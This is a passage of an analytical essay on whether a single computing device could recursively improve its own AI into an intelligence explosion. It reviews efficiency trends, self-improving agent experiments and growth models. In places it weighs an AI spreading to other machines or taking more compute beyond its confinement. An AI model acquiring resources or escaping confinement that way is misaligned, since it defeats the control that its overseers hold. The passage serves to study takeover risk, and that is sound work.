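| 6× | Ho, Denain and colleagues, many tests combined | 5½ |
| 16× | Scher, catching up, median | 3½ |
| 60× | Scher, catching up, weighted average | 2½ |

Some of this progress has already happened. If efficiency has improved 3× a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the device could now train an equally good model in about 34 years. Matching a more capable model doesn't add much to the wait if that rate holds. GPT-5 would need an efficiency gain of about 62,000×, which takes one year longer than the gain needed for GPT-4.

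The more serious problem is that these rates come from the work of the whole field, with thousands of researchers and many data centres. To match even the slower rates, a device working alone would have to do the useful part of all that research itself. The wait could be shorter if AI researchers turn out to be much faster than people. The Epoch AI article gives roughly a 15% chance that efficiency could rise by five orders of magnitude in a year once AI does the research, which would more than cover the factor of 19,000. But that estimate is for an industry with data centres full of AI researchers.

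Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues give another reason not to rely on long extrapolations, which is that they never observed a gain of even 10,000× in their data. They also say their work gives no compelling evidence that anyone can train an extremely small model to match a much larger one by combining all the modern improvements.

### Experiments on small machines

Karpathy's nanochat, a small language model that anyone can download and train, shows how better methods have made a modest target easier to reach. In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2, using 32 of Google's AI chips for a week. By early 2026, nanochat could match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on a machine with eight H100s, for $73. A single H100 would need about a day.

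The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years. Byrnes suggests this might break down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from better learning methods and 2.5× from using the chips more efficiently. The software share, which is the product of the last three factors, would then be about 100×, or a little under 2× a year. His breakdown is a rough plausibility check, and nobody has measured the separate parts.

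Progress was much faster in a contest based on Karpathy's earlier program, NanoGPT. Competitors try to train a small, 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under three about a year later, a more than fifteenfold speedup. A good part of this came from fitting the program closely to one machine and one target. An update to PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks, alone made training 9% faster. Gains from such tuning soon run out, as do other gains from keeping a chip busier. Byrnes guesses that tuning can make a hasty first version about 20× faster, but that only about 3× might remain some months later.

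At least one idea from the contest also worked for far larger models. Keller Jordan, who ran the contest, developed Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's internal numbers. Moonshot AI adapted it and reported that the adapted method needed about half as much computation as the standard one. The company then used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion internal numbers. This fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the relative efficiency of older methods of this kind barely changed with scale.

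People made most of those improvements. In March 2026, Karpathy released a program called autoresearch that lets an AI agent look for improvements by itself. The agent edits the code for training a small language model, then trains the model for five minutes on a single Nvidia chip. It keeps the change only if the model predicts text better, then tries again. ModelsLab, a company that sells access to AI models, reports that the agent ran 83 experiments in its first session and kept 15 of the changes. The model's error on unseen text fell by about 2.5%.

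In a longer run of about two days, the agent tried roughly 700 changes to a 12-layer model and kept about 20. Karpathy said the ones it kept also worked on a 24-layer model. Together, they cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level on the nanochat leaderboard by 11%.

There is no evidence that an agent could keep cutting the training time by 11% every two days, which would multiply to a 19,000× speedup in under six months. The agent kept 18% of its changes in the first session and about 3% in the longer run. The runs may have started from different points, so this drop is only weak evidence that improvements were getting harder to find.

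The experiment also depended on more than the single chip, which trained only the small model. The agent was a large commercial language model, which normally runs in its developer's data centre, and none of its changes affected the agent itself. For self-improvement to take place on one device, that device would have to run both the agent and its experiments, and the improvements would have to make the next agent better.

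The New Guard, a blog, describes a repeat of Karpathy's experiment on a laptop with a third of the memory his setup assumes. Over 127 experiments, the agent worked out that its analysis was statistically meaningless, and later made one discovery that helped more than the previous 60 experiments combined. This is a single informal account, but it illustrates that when each change has a tiny effect, a small machine has to repeat many trials to tell an improvement from luck.

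Whether gains found on small models carry over to larger ones matters most if the AI plans to spread to other machines. An AI that stays on its device can use an improvement that works only at its own size. But it may miss its best opportunities, because an improvement whose benefit grows with scale can look small or even harmful in a short test. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers may need large experiments even to recognise such an improvement.

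### How much room software has left

In the same rough note that covers the limits of chips, Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude before it reaches its limits. They start by comparing a future AI model, GPT-6, with a person. They estimate that a brain uses 10²⁴ FLOP to learn over a lifetime. They assume that GPT-6 will need 10²⁹, supposing that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 will be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If an operation in the model is as useful as one in the brain, GPT-6 will be five orders of magnitude less efficient than a person.

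Davidson and colleagues then argue that the brain is itself far from the limit. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and much of the material they learn from is poor. Evolution had to work within biological constraints, and people can share knowledge only through language. They think these factors leave room for another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 17, with 13 in the middle.

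The first five orders of magnitude depend heavily on the assumed size of GPT-6. Training GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only 66 times their figure of 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime. Even if software became as efficient as the brain, the device would need 79 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Byrnes's lower figure for the brain gave five years. On their figures, the device would have to learn much more efficiently than a person. An improvement of four orders of magnitude over the brain, the low end of their range, would cut the 79 years to about three days.

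If Davidson and colleagues are even roughly right, software could improve enough to allow a one-device explosion. But the part of their estimate that matters most to a small machine is also the most speculative, because no program yet learns as efficiently as a person, let alone 10,000 times more efficiently. Even with enough room for improvement, progress could be slow. At 3× a year, 13 orders of magnitude would take 27 years, and at the 1.57× that Patel and Han measured, they would take 66.

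## Whether intelligence is simple enough for a machine to improve alone

Even if software has thirteen orders of magnitude of room to improve, the improvements still have to be found, and Premise 3 is that the device can find them on its own. How hard that would be depends partly on what intelligence consists of. If it rests on a few ideas, one machine might find them and get better at everything at once, but if it is a large stock of separate skills, the machine would have to improve them one by one.

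### One learning method for everything

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that intelligence needs only a few ideas, a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His main evidence is the human cortex. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he believes that nearly all of it uses the same learning method, starting from random connections. The instructions for building it have to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also has to describe the rest of the body.

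Byrnes adds that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people invented farming, science and rockets, which he thinks have no direct connection to the tasks their ancestors faced on the African savannah. Anyone with an ordinary brain can also pick up the controls of a new kind of robot and improve within hours. He expects an AI with the right learning method to be just as versatile. One commenter objects to the farming example because hunter-gatherers had long burned land and encouraged useful plants, but this objection doesn't apply to rockets.

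The genome argument is weaker than it seems. The human genome doesn't contain what a person learns, so it should be compared with the code that trains a large language model rather than with the model itself. The genome's 3 billion or so letters take up about 750 megabytes at 2 bits each, far less than the model, but the training code is short too. Another commenter points out that a page or less is enough to describe each main part of today's method.

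A short description can also be very hard to find. A random twenty-character password fits on one line, but nobody can guess it. Byrnes accepts this and uses it to explain why researchers haven't found the core yet. He compares it to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics whose proof might look simple once someone has it. The comparison helps him answer people who say that a better method would have turned up by now, but it also makes it harder to believe that a single device would find one.

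In Byrnes's own scenario, people make the discovery. He guesses that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would then take 0 to 30 person-years of research, spread over two years at most. *AI 2027* (2025) estimated millions of person-years for the same step. Byrnes thinks the decisive part is already over by the time an AI is excellent at AI research. His argument therefore supports a sudden jump on modest hardware better than it supports a machine that improves itself.

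Byrnes also lists ways such an AI could surpass people. It could have more neurons, run faster, care more about ideas than about status, and make copies of itself that pool what they learn. But extra neurons and copies need more hardware, which a single device can't add.

### Replies to Byrnes

Several critics reply that weaker versions of any new method would come first. In one form of this argument, which Byrnes associates with Christiano, developers would make AI faster and larger and run more copies of it early on, to make up for whatever it still lacked. These gains would already have been made by the time AI reached human level, so progress would be gradual and other people would have time to notice it.

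Byrnes answers that progress would be gradual only if some obstacle let the AI do impressive work but kept it short of superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one. He also expects a weak version to attract little money or attention, because language models would already do most of what it could do. It might be like probabilistic programming today, which has a few niche uses but which most people ignore.

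His failure to think of an obstacle is only weak evidence, since large projects often hit unforeseen delays. In a footnote he considers whether there are ten thousand small obstacles instead of one big one, but sets this aside because he thinks the core of intelligence is simple. So his answer works only for readers who already accept that intelligence rests on a few ideas.

Other critics point out that different designs perform much alike. One commenter names RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, which match the Transformer without substantially beating it, and concludes that they all share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another replies that the bottleneck may lie in the general approach they have in common. Byrnes notes that LSTMs and Transformers already differ in how much they gain from extra computation, so he expects a very different learning method to follow an entirely different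 curve. Tests within one family of designs can't show how designs outside it would perform. But the only known example outside the family is the brain, and dozens of theories about how the cortex learns contradict one another.

### Thousands of separate skills

Hanson thinks "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks on average. In 2014, replying to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he argued that people are good at these tasks because evolution filled their brains with well-honed modules. Programmers have spent some seventy years building a similar stock of software. Much of their work is rewriting old modules for slightly different situations, because software tends to fail outside the setting its makers had in mind. They would prefer to write one module that works everywhere, but this is usually hard.

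Suppose an AI relies equally on 1,000 modules, and a device can make one of them twice as good each day. The first day's work improves the AI by 0.1%, and the device needs nearly three years to make the AI twice as good overall. If all the AI's skills came from a single learning method instead, doubling the quality of that method would improve every skill at once.

Hanson compares the idea of a lone superintelligence to a mistake someone might have made in the year 1000. Told that "industry" was coming and involved iron and coal, they might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square, but industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Hanson adds that in nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw one architecture make a huge difference over other reasonable choices.

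Hanson wrote this before large language models existed. A single design, trained mostly to predict text, can now translate, write programs and answer science questions, though nobody built a module for each. The switch to the Transformer also brought a far larger gain than his experience would suggest, at least at large scale. Both facts count against him. But developers needed enormous amounts of text and computation to achieve these results, which fits his view that good ideas mostly can't be put to use until hardware is cheap enough.

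Language models also still need help with particular jobs. Byrnes describes how developers might prepare one to run a restaurant by collecting emails from successful owners or building a simulated restaurant for practice. This resembles Hanson's picture of skills added one at a time. Byrnes replies that a brain-like AI would simply learn the job. Hanson may therefore be right about existing AI, and Byrnes about a kind that nobody has built.

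Even a machine with one general learning method might be unable to improve that method. Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, distinguishes getting better at a task from getting better at learning. When he wrote, deep learning, which uses large neural networks, had greatly improved speech recognition, but the networks that recognised speech couldn't design better ones, so people had to. He adds that people, too, find it much easier to learn a new skill than to become better learners. His point about networks is weaker now that language models write code, but Karpathy's agent improved another model's training, not its own.

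### Naam's 70% and the N² problem

The work needed to design a better mind might also grow faster than the ability to do it. The novelist Ramez Naam argued this in two guest posts on the blog of fellow novelist Charles Stross. Hertling (2014) praised both posts in *The singularity is still closer than it appears* but offered a "slight rebuttal", comparing the question to a chain of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

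In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern quotes and disputes Naam's main example, which comes from chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computation than it did in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard because the work rises so steeply with the size of the problem. Even with the fastest and least accurate methods, the work rises with N², so a problem twice as large takes four times the work. Naam writes that if designing a mind is also an N² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself.

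The figure doesn't follow from his assumptions. Let the team's intelligence be 1, and suppose the team builds an AI with an intelligence of 2. In an N² problem, the intelligence of the product rises with the square root of the designer's ability. With twice the team's ability and the same time, the AI can therefore build a successor with an intelligence of

2 × √2 ≈ 2.83

This is 141% of its own level. Naam seems to have divided by √2, which gives 71%, when he should have multiplied. Gwern's simpler objection is that the AI could always copy itself, which would give it a successor 100% as intelligent.

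The corrected arithmetic still supports part of Naam's conclusion. If every generation follows the same rule, their levels are 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and 3.83, and no generation reaches 4. In his second post, Naam presents a reader's graph in which growth levels off like this for almost any difficulty that rises faster than proportionally. But the level that growth approaches depends heavily on how fast difficulty rises.

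| Difficulty of designing a mind of intelligence N | Ceiling, if a team at level 1 builds an AI at level 2 |
|---|---|
| N³ | 2.8 |
| N² | 4 |
| N^1.5 | 8 |
| N^1.2 | 64 |
| N^1.1 | 2,048 |
| N | None; each generation doubles |

An AI that stopped at 2,048 times the ability of its makers would have gone through an intelligence explosion by any ordinary standard. Naam gives no evidence that the exponent is 2 rather than 1.1. He picks N² because it describes the fastest methods in chemistry, but chemistry is only an analogy here.

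In the calculation, every generation also starts from scratch. Suppose instead that each AI builds on earlier work, so that going from N to N + 1 takes only the extra (N + 1)² − N² = 2N + 1 units of work. An AI that does N units a month then gets from 2 to 3 in two and a half months, and from 10 to 11 in 2.1 months. Intelligence keeps rising without limit, but at a nearly steady rate rather than explosively.

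Gwern replies more broadly that steep difficulty in theory often matters little in practice. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities, becomes hopeless in the worst case as the list grows. Yet programs have found the exact answer for 85,900 cities. For 1,904,711 places around the world, they have found a route within 0.05% of the shortest possible length, which is close enough for most users.

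Small advantages can also have large effects. Using chess ratings, Gwern calculates that a leading 2016 chess program would win about 94% of games and 99.8% of five-game matches against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. This is a good answer to the claim that a slightly better AI would make little difference to the world, but it doesn't show that the AI could go on to improve itself.

Gwern's most important objection is that Naam holds the amount of computing power fixed, when a capable AI could buy or take more. He grants that a fixed amount might suit "an AI permanently confined to a single computer", but he doubts that an AI that can't get out could be very intelligent. His objection therefore strengthens the case for a runaway explosion only if the AI spreads to other computers or belongs to a project with many machines. For an AI that stays on its device, Naam's model still counts against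 an explosion once its arithmetic is corrected, though its exponent is unknown.

### Claimed limits on a closed system

Some theorists argue that a program that receives nothing from outside can't improve much, however much computation it does. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) collects many of their arguments. One relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result implying that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a particular way, such as intelligently. A machine that searched all possible programs for a better version of itself therefore couldn't reliably check every candidate.

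But engineers, human or artificial, have to check only the programs they design, and can reject any that are too hard to understand. Yampolskiy accepts that a search among programs designed for a specific goal avoids Rice's theorem. He thinks such a search still needs a way to decide what counts as better. A change might make the machine better at chess but worse at poker, and nobody knows how to test for intelligence well above the tester's own.

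Yampolskiy also offers a short proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. If a program that can't solve some problem rewrites itself and then solves it, the rewriting was part of its way of solving the problem, so it could solve the problem all along, which is a contradiction. The proof works only if "can solve" includes everything the program might do after unlimited rewriting. With a deadline, the contradiction disappears, because a program that needs a year for a task today might spend a week rewriting itself and then need only a day.

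Another argument is that a machine can't fully understand itself, just as a squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain. On this view, a complete model of the machine would fill its memory and leave no room for the results of the analysis. This assumes that improvement requires a complete model. But natural selection improved brains without any model of them, and Karpathy's agent kept whichever changes passed a five-minute test.

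The programmer Matt Mahoney tried to define the idea of a closed system precisely. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), he asked for a simulation of recursive self-improvement in which programs work out for themselves how to improve. The simulation had to exclude both outside advice and outside tests that select the best programs. In the model he developed, as Yampolskiy describes it, a goal is a rule that scores a program's output, and each program writes a successor that scores better. Mahoney proved that the algorithmic complexity of the nth program, the length of the shortest description that reproduces it, grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

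Anyone who has the original program can recreate the nth one by letting each program write the next. A full description of the nth program therefore needs only the original and the number n, which takes about log₂ n binary digits to write. The machine has added about 20 bits to what it started with after a million generations, and about 30 after a billion.

Yampolskiy concludes that such a machine could gain very little knowledge. That is right if knowledge means information about the outside world, but Mahoney's measure, algorithmic complexity, ignores how long a calculation takes. A short program could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, but no computer would ever finish running it. A table of the best move in every position contains almost no extra information by this measure, since the short program could in principle produce it. Yet a player with the table would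 be unbeatable in any position that wasn't already lost. Mahoney's theorem limits how many new facts a sealed machine can learn, but leaves open how capable it could become by working out the consequences of what it already has.

In a September 2008 mailing-list exchange, *Re: A model of RSI*, Mahoney called the self-improving program he had written "rather trivial". A critic answered that self-rewriting is "only an illusion", because there is no real difference between a program and its data. This is true in principle, but a fixed program that stores better and better methods as data would be just as capable as one that rewrites itself. In *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, Mahoney guessed that such a program might need to start with at least a description of its hardware or programming language, plus some model of its environment, whose complexity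 he didn't know. A device that starts with a downloaded language model would have a good deal of both.

Benthall treats prediction as a necessary part of intelligence, and he bases his claim that hardware and outside data limit it on Bayes' rule. The rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

A machine that follows the rule can improve in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, calculate faster, start with a better prior probability P(H), or get better data. Benthall argues that accuracy can't improve beyond a perfect calculation, and that the hardware limits speed. The machine can't choose a better prior intelligently, because by definition the prior contains only what the machine hasn't learned from data. The remaining way to improve is to get better data, which has no fixed limit.

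Suppose the machine thinks a change to its code has a 10% chance of being useful. It runs a test that 80% of useful changes pass and 20% of useless ones pass. If the change passes, Bayes' rule puts its chance of being useful at 31%, and no amount of intelligence can get more than that out of the result. Passing a second, independent test of the same accuracy would raise the chance to 64%.

The example supports Benthall's point about data, but it also exposes a gap in his argument. A machine can test whether a piece of code works by running it, which requires nothing from the outside world except electricity. His limits on accuracy and speed would also constrain a machine only near the end of its improvement, and he doesn't estimate how far away they are. Exact Bayesian calculation takes so much computation that practical AI relies on rough shortcuts, which leaves a great deal of room for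 better ones. Benthall's argument is sound for a machine that already uses its hardware and data almost perfectly, but no existing AI comes close to doing so.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

Researchers have built many programs that modify themselves, and most soon stopped improving. Yampolskiy roughly estimates that an optimising compiler run on its own code might get 20% faster in the first round and 3% faster in the second, then stop improving after a few more rounds.

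The most ambitious design on paper is AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* describes it as a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for improvements. It makes a change only after proving, from axioms that describe its hardware, code and goal, that the change is useful. This rules out harmful changes if the axioms are true. But a proof about something as complicated as an AI's future performance could take impossibly long to find, and many good changes may have no proof at all.

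Recent systems use testing instead of proof. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews these systems, grouping them by which part changes. Some revise only their instructions or answers, some build a library of skills, some alter the model's weights, and some rewrite the code that controls what a language model does and which tools it uses.

The gains from Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, level off after a few rounds. Without an outside check on what is correct, models often fail to fix their own reasoning and can make their answers worse. Zhang and colleagues find that most such loops also produce early gains that quickly level off, and conclude that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve.

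The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions to branch from, got further than most attempts at self-improvement. In its developers' tests in 2025, it raised its score on a set of real software repairs from 20% to 50%. The language model that proposed the changes stayed the same. Better surrounding code can improve a fixed model's results, but only up to the limit of the model's abilities. On a single device, this kind of rewriting takes little computation, while going beyond the model's limits would require training it further.

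Zhang and colleagues suspect that a deeper obstacle is a complexity threshold like the one von Neumann proposed for machines that build other machines. He thought that machines below some critical complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it could build equally or more complex ones. An AI system would cross the threshold Zhang and colleagues propose when it could obtain a full description of its own workings, simulate them and pick out what to change. A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene implies that a program can have access to its own complete code without an infinite regress, so self-reference alone doesn't rule out crossing the threshold. Zhang and colleagues admit that the theorem doesn't show which side of it present models are on. Their evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that a fixed model runs out of useful edits to suggest.

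Even the more successful systems depend on people to define progress. The Darwin Gödel Machine needs benchmarks and scoring rules that people designed, and once a program passes every task in a benchmark, its score can't show whether the next change helps. A newer system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, removes that fixed ceiling by letting the evaluators evolve along with the programs they judge. But a device working alone would then need some other way to tell whether its programs were getting better or its evaluators were getting more lenient.

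## When self-improvement runs away and when it fades

A device's progress could slow to a crawl if each improvement takes longer to find than the last, even if the device keeps finding real improvements and can tell them from false ones. Premise 4 is that each gain leads to the next soon enough for the process to run away. Most recent work on the question starts from economists' standard equation for growth that feeds on itself.

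### The growth equation

Let A stand for an AI's capability and dA/dt for how fast it rises. The simplest model is

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here k sets the speed of growth, and the returns parameter r sets the kind of growth. If r is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and the doubling times shrink so quickly that A becomes infinite on a definite date. Mathematicians call this a singularity. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line, called an asymptote, without crossing it.

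The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent models arrive at a value for r. They begin with an equation for the growth of technology that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but if λ is 0.5, it raises the rate by only 41%. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

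When AI does all the research, better software also produces more labour. If a new method lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, L doubles. So L = CA, where C is the amount of hardware and A is now the efficiency of the software. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

so r = 1 + λ − β. Growth runs away if λ is greater than β, which means that the extra labour from each gain more than makes up for the extra difficulty of the next one.

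On one device, C never changes, so it only affects k. Suppose λ is 0.5, A starts at 1 and k is 1 a year. Then r is 1.2 if β is 0.3, and 0.8 if β is 0.7.

| Level of A | Time needed if r = 1.2 | Time needed if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 9 months |
| 10 | 1.8 years | 2.9 years |
| 100 | 3.0 years | 7.6 years |
| 1,000 | 3.7 years | 15 years |
| 1,000,000 | 4.7 years | 74 years |

When r is 1.2, A becomes infinite after exactly five years. When r is 0.8, A reaches only 32 in that time and never becomes infinite. As with Bostrom's formula, though, the two cases are hard to tell apart during the first doubling.

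Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite this way. The claim is only that the equation might fit well for a large part of the rise, until some limit takes effect. He also points out that if A is efficiency, the equation describes a growing number of equally clever researchers, so it leaves out any rise in their intelligence.

Since C doesn't appear in r, a small machine can run away in this model whenever a large one can, but much more slowly. The original Colossus had the computing power of about 50,000 B200s. With λ at 0.5 and the same software, it would make progress about 224 times as fast as a single B200 (roughly the square root of 50,000). If Colossus would take five years to run away, the B200 would take more than 1,100 years. A lower λ would narrow the gap, since extra hardware would then help less, but it would also lower r.

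### Estimates of the returns parameter

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models. Their ranges include values above and below 1. They find a runaway hard to rule out, but stress that researchers have only very imperfect measures of the effort put into AI software and the progress that results.

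Forethought puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gives about a 60% chance that progress would speed up after AI takes over the research. These figures can't be compared directly with the table above, because Forethought defines r as λα/β, where α measures how much extra thinking helps when the computing power for experiments stays the same. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, but other values differ. If λα is 0.5, Forethought's median of 1.2 corresponds to an r of 1.08 in the growth equation, and the runaway takes 12 years instead of five.

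Forethought also assumes that r falls by the same amount with every doubling, until it reaches zero at the limit of what software can do. If r starts at 1.2 and software efficiency can still rise by ten orders of magnitude (about 33 doublings), r drops below 1 after five or six doublings. Progress therefore stops accelerating once efficiency has risen nearly 50-fold, although efficiency keeps rising at a slowing pace for much longer.

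Forethought ran this model many times with different values and found about a 60% chance that software alone would pack more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would pack in more than ten. A commenter on Forethought's post worried that the formal presentation would make readers think the estimates were better founded than they are. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and says it doesn't put much faith in the exact numbers.

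The results also depend on a starting point that no single device can match. Forethought supposes that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. This makes software progress about eight times faster before any acceleration begins. In one of its examples, the company starts with 30,000 such AIs. By Carlsmith's best guess, a single B200 could run about two researchers at human speed.

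Even a good estimate of r from past data might not hold once AI does the research. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) objects that the standard equation treats λ as constant however many researchers there are, which implies that enough researchers could make progress at any speed. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each change, probably over several rounds.

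How much research people or AIs can usefully do at once depends on their methods for dividing the work and combining the results, which Trammell calls parallelization technology. If these methods improve at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual conclusion about r still holds. If they improve more slowly, a runaway may take longer or turn into steady exponential growth at a higher rate. Past data can therefore count against a runaway if it shows that efficiency has grown more slowly than research effort, but it can't establish that a runaway would happen.

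A device with few AI researchers is less likely to hit this limit than a data centre with millions. It could still hit it, because a modern chip has to run about 300 copies of a model side by side to use its full speed, and those copies probably share the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

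### Why real loops move in steps

Ord's main objection to the growth equation is that it assumes each tiny gain immediately speeds up the search for the next. In practice, he argues, an AI has to design a change, test it and perhaps train a successor before the successor can begin on the next change. He compares this to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps at that interval. Listeners often can't hear such short steps, but a step in AI development can last months or years.

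Ord calls the time for one turn of the loop the generation time. If Aₙ is the capability after n turns, then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

where f gives the gain from one turn. Suppose the gain is A², and A starts at 1. In the continuous equation, with time in years, A becomes infinite after one year. If each turn takes a year instead, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, since the number of digits roughly doubles each turn, but A is never infinite. Only a finite number of turns fit into any stretch of time, and each adds a finite amount. The same is true for any f, however steep, as long as the generation time can't fall below some minimum.

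Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without ever reaching a vertical asymptote. This is possible even in a continuous model, although not in the usual one with a fixed power r. Ord's example is

dA/dt = A log A

Starting at 2, A reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it never becomes infinite. An equation like this might apply if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher gained a little from the others' work, so that output per researcher rose with the logarithm of A. Such cases form a narrow band between exponential growth and a singularity in continuous models, but they are the normal result in models with steps whenever the gains grow more than proportionally.

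To reach a singularity, the loop must complete infinitely many turns in a finite time, which Ord calls the Zeno condition. This requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough. Turns of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on all fit into one year, but the total time for turns of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on grows without limit, even though each turn is shorter than the last. The total gain must also grow without limit, which Ord calls the boundlessness condition. He proves that A reaches a singularity if and only if both conditions hold.

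His theorem implies, surprisingly, that the size of the gains hardly matters. Suppose the nth turn takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2 to the power A. Growth is extraordinarily fast, but there is no singularity. Now suppose the nth turn takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 of a year, and adds only 1/n to A. The gains are much smaller, but A reaches infinity in a finite time.

### Solomonoff's doublings

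In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a process that meets both of Ord's conditions. Ord retells it with computers that double in speed every two years. Once AI researchers running on those computers do the work needed for the next doubling, each doubling also speeds up the researchers. The first doubling then takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months, so infinitely many fit into four years. Yudkowsky's calculation with computer chips follows the same pattern.

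Hans Moravec later showed that a singularity doesn't require machines to double in speed with each generation. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, and the first takes two years, all the generations fit into about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time has no limit and there is no singularity. Speeds would have to grow only slightly faster than this for the total time to be finite.

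Ord regards the example as instructive but unrealistic. Chip progress has needed ever more researchers and money, and a factory can't produce a new generation of chips instantly. Even a modest limit on speed, such as a minimum of one month per doubling, changes the outcome. Solomonoff's first five doublings would still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, but each later one would take a month. After the four years, the computers would be 64 times as fast as at the start, instead of infinitely fast. Their speed would then still grow exponentially, by a factor of 4,096 a year.

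Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion might go through similar phases. At first, human researchers produce ordinary exponential growth. As AI takes over the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, and eventually levels off. He adds that progress could be dangerous even without an intelligence explosion, because AI that made research ten times faster would deliver a decade of progress every year.

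His analysis makes early signs hard to interpret. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but the pattern wouldn't point to a singularity. Whether growth is exponential can also depend on the measure. Chess programs have improved roughly steadily in Elo ratings, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a given opponent have grown exponentially. Some measures can even become infinite harmlessly. If an AI stops making mistakes on one kind of task, its average time between failures becomes infinite, which only means it gets all of those tasks right.

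### Slow and fast loops on one device

Ord doesn't discuss single devices, so what follows extends his reasoning. A device can train a successor from scratch, adjust its current model's weights, or edit the tools and instructions around that model. These loops have very different generation times.

Retraining is the slowest form of self-improvement. A B200 would need about five years to train even a brain-like learner, which nobody yet knows how to write. Better software could shorten later turns. If efficiency doubles with every turn and the device uses all of the gain to train faster, the turns take 5, 2.5, 1.25 years and so on, and the whole series takes ten years. But each successor then gets no more effective compute than the first, so it trains faster without being much more capable. If the device instead splits the gain evenly between speed and effective compute, each turn takes about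 71% as long as the last and provides 41% more effective compute. The whole series then takes 17 years, more than eight of them for the first two turns. Both calculations assume that efficiency keeps doubling forever and that training time can shrink to nothing.

Adjusting an existing model takes hours or days, and rewriting its tools may take only seconds. These short loops look far more promising for a single device, but they improve only part of the system. Ord expects that an AI that repeatedly redesigns its tools without changing the underlying model would make some gains and then stall.

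A formula in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows why. If a task has two necessary steps whose computing costs add up, its overall efficiency A depends on the efficiencies of the steps, A₁ and A₂:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose the two steps require equal resources at first and the AI can improve only one. Even if that step comes to require none, the whole task becomes only twice as efficient. Tom Cunningham, the work's lead author, and his colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Progress accelerates for a while, then stops until something improves the other step. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad makes the same argument about AI in general, which depends on search, computation, storage and many other components, any of which could limit overall progress.

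The mathematician Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, offers a way to weigh a loop's speed against its strength. He defines a reproduction number, much like the one for an infectious disease:

R = χa/σ

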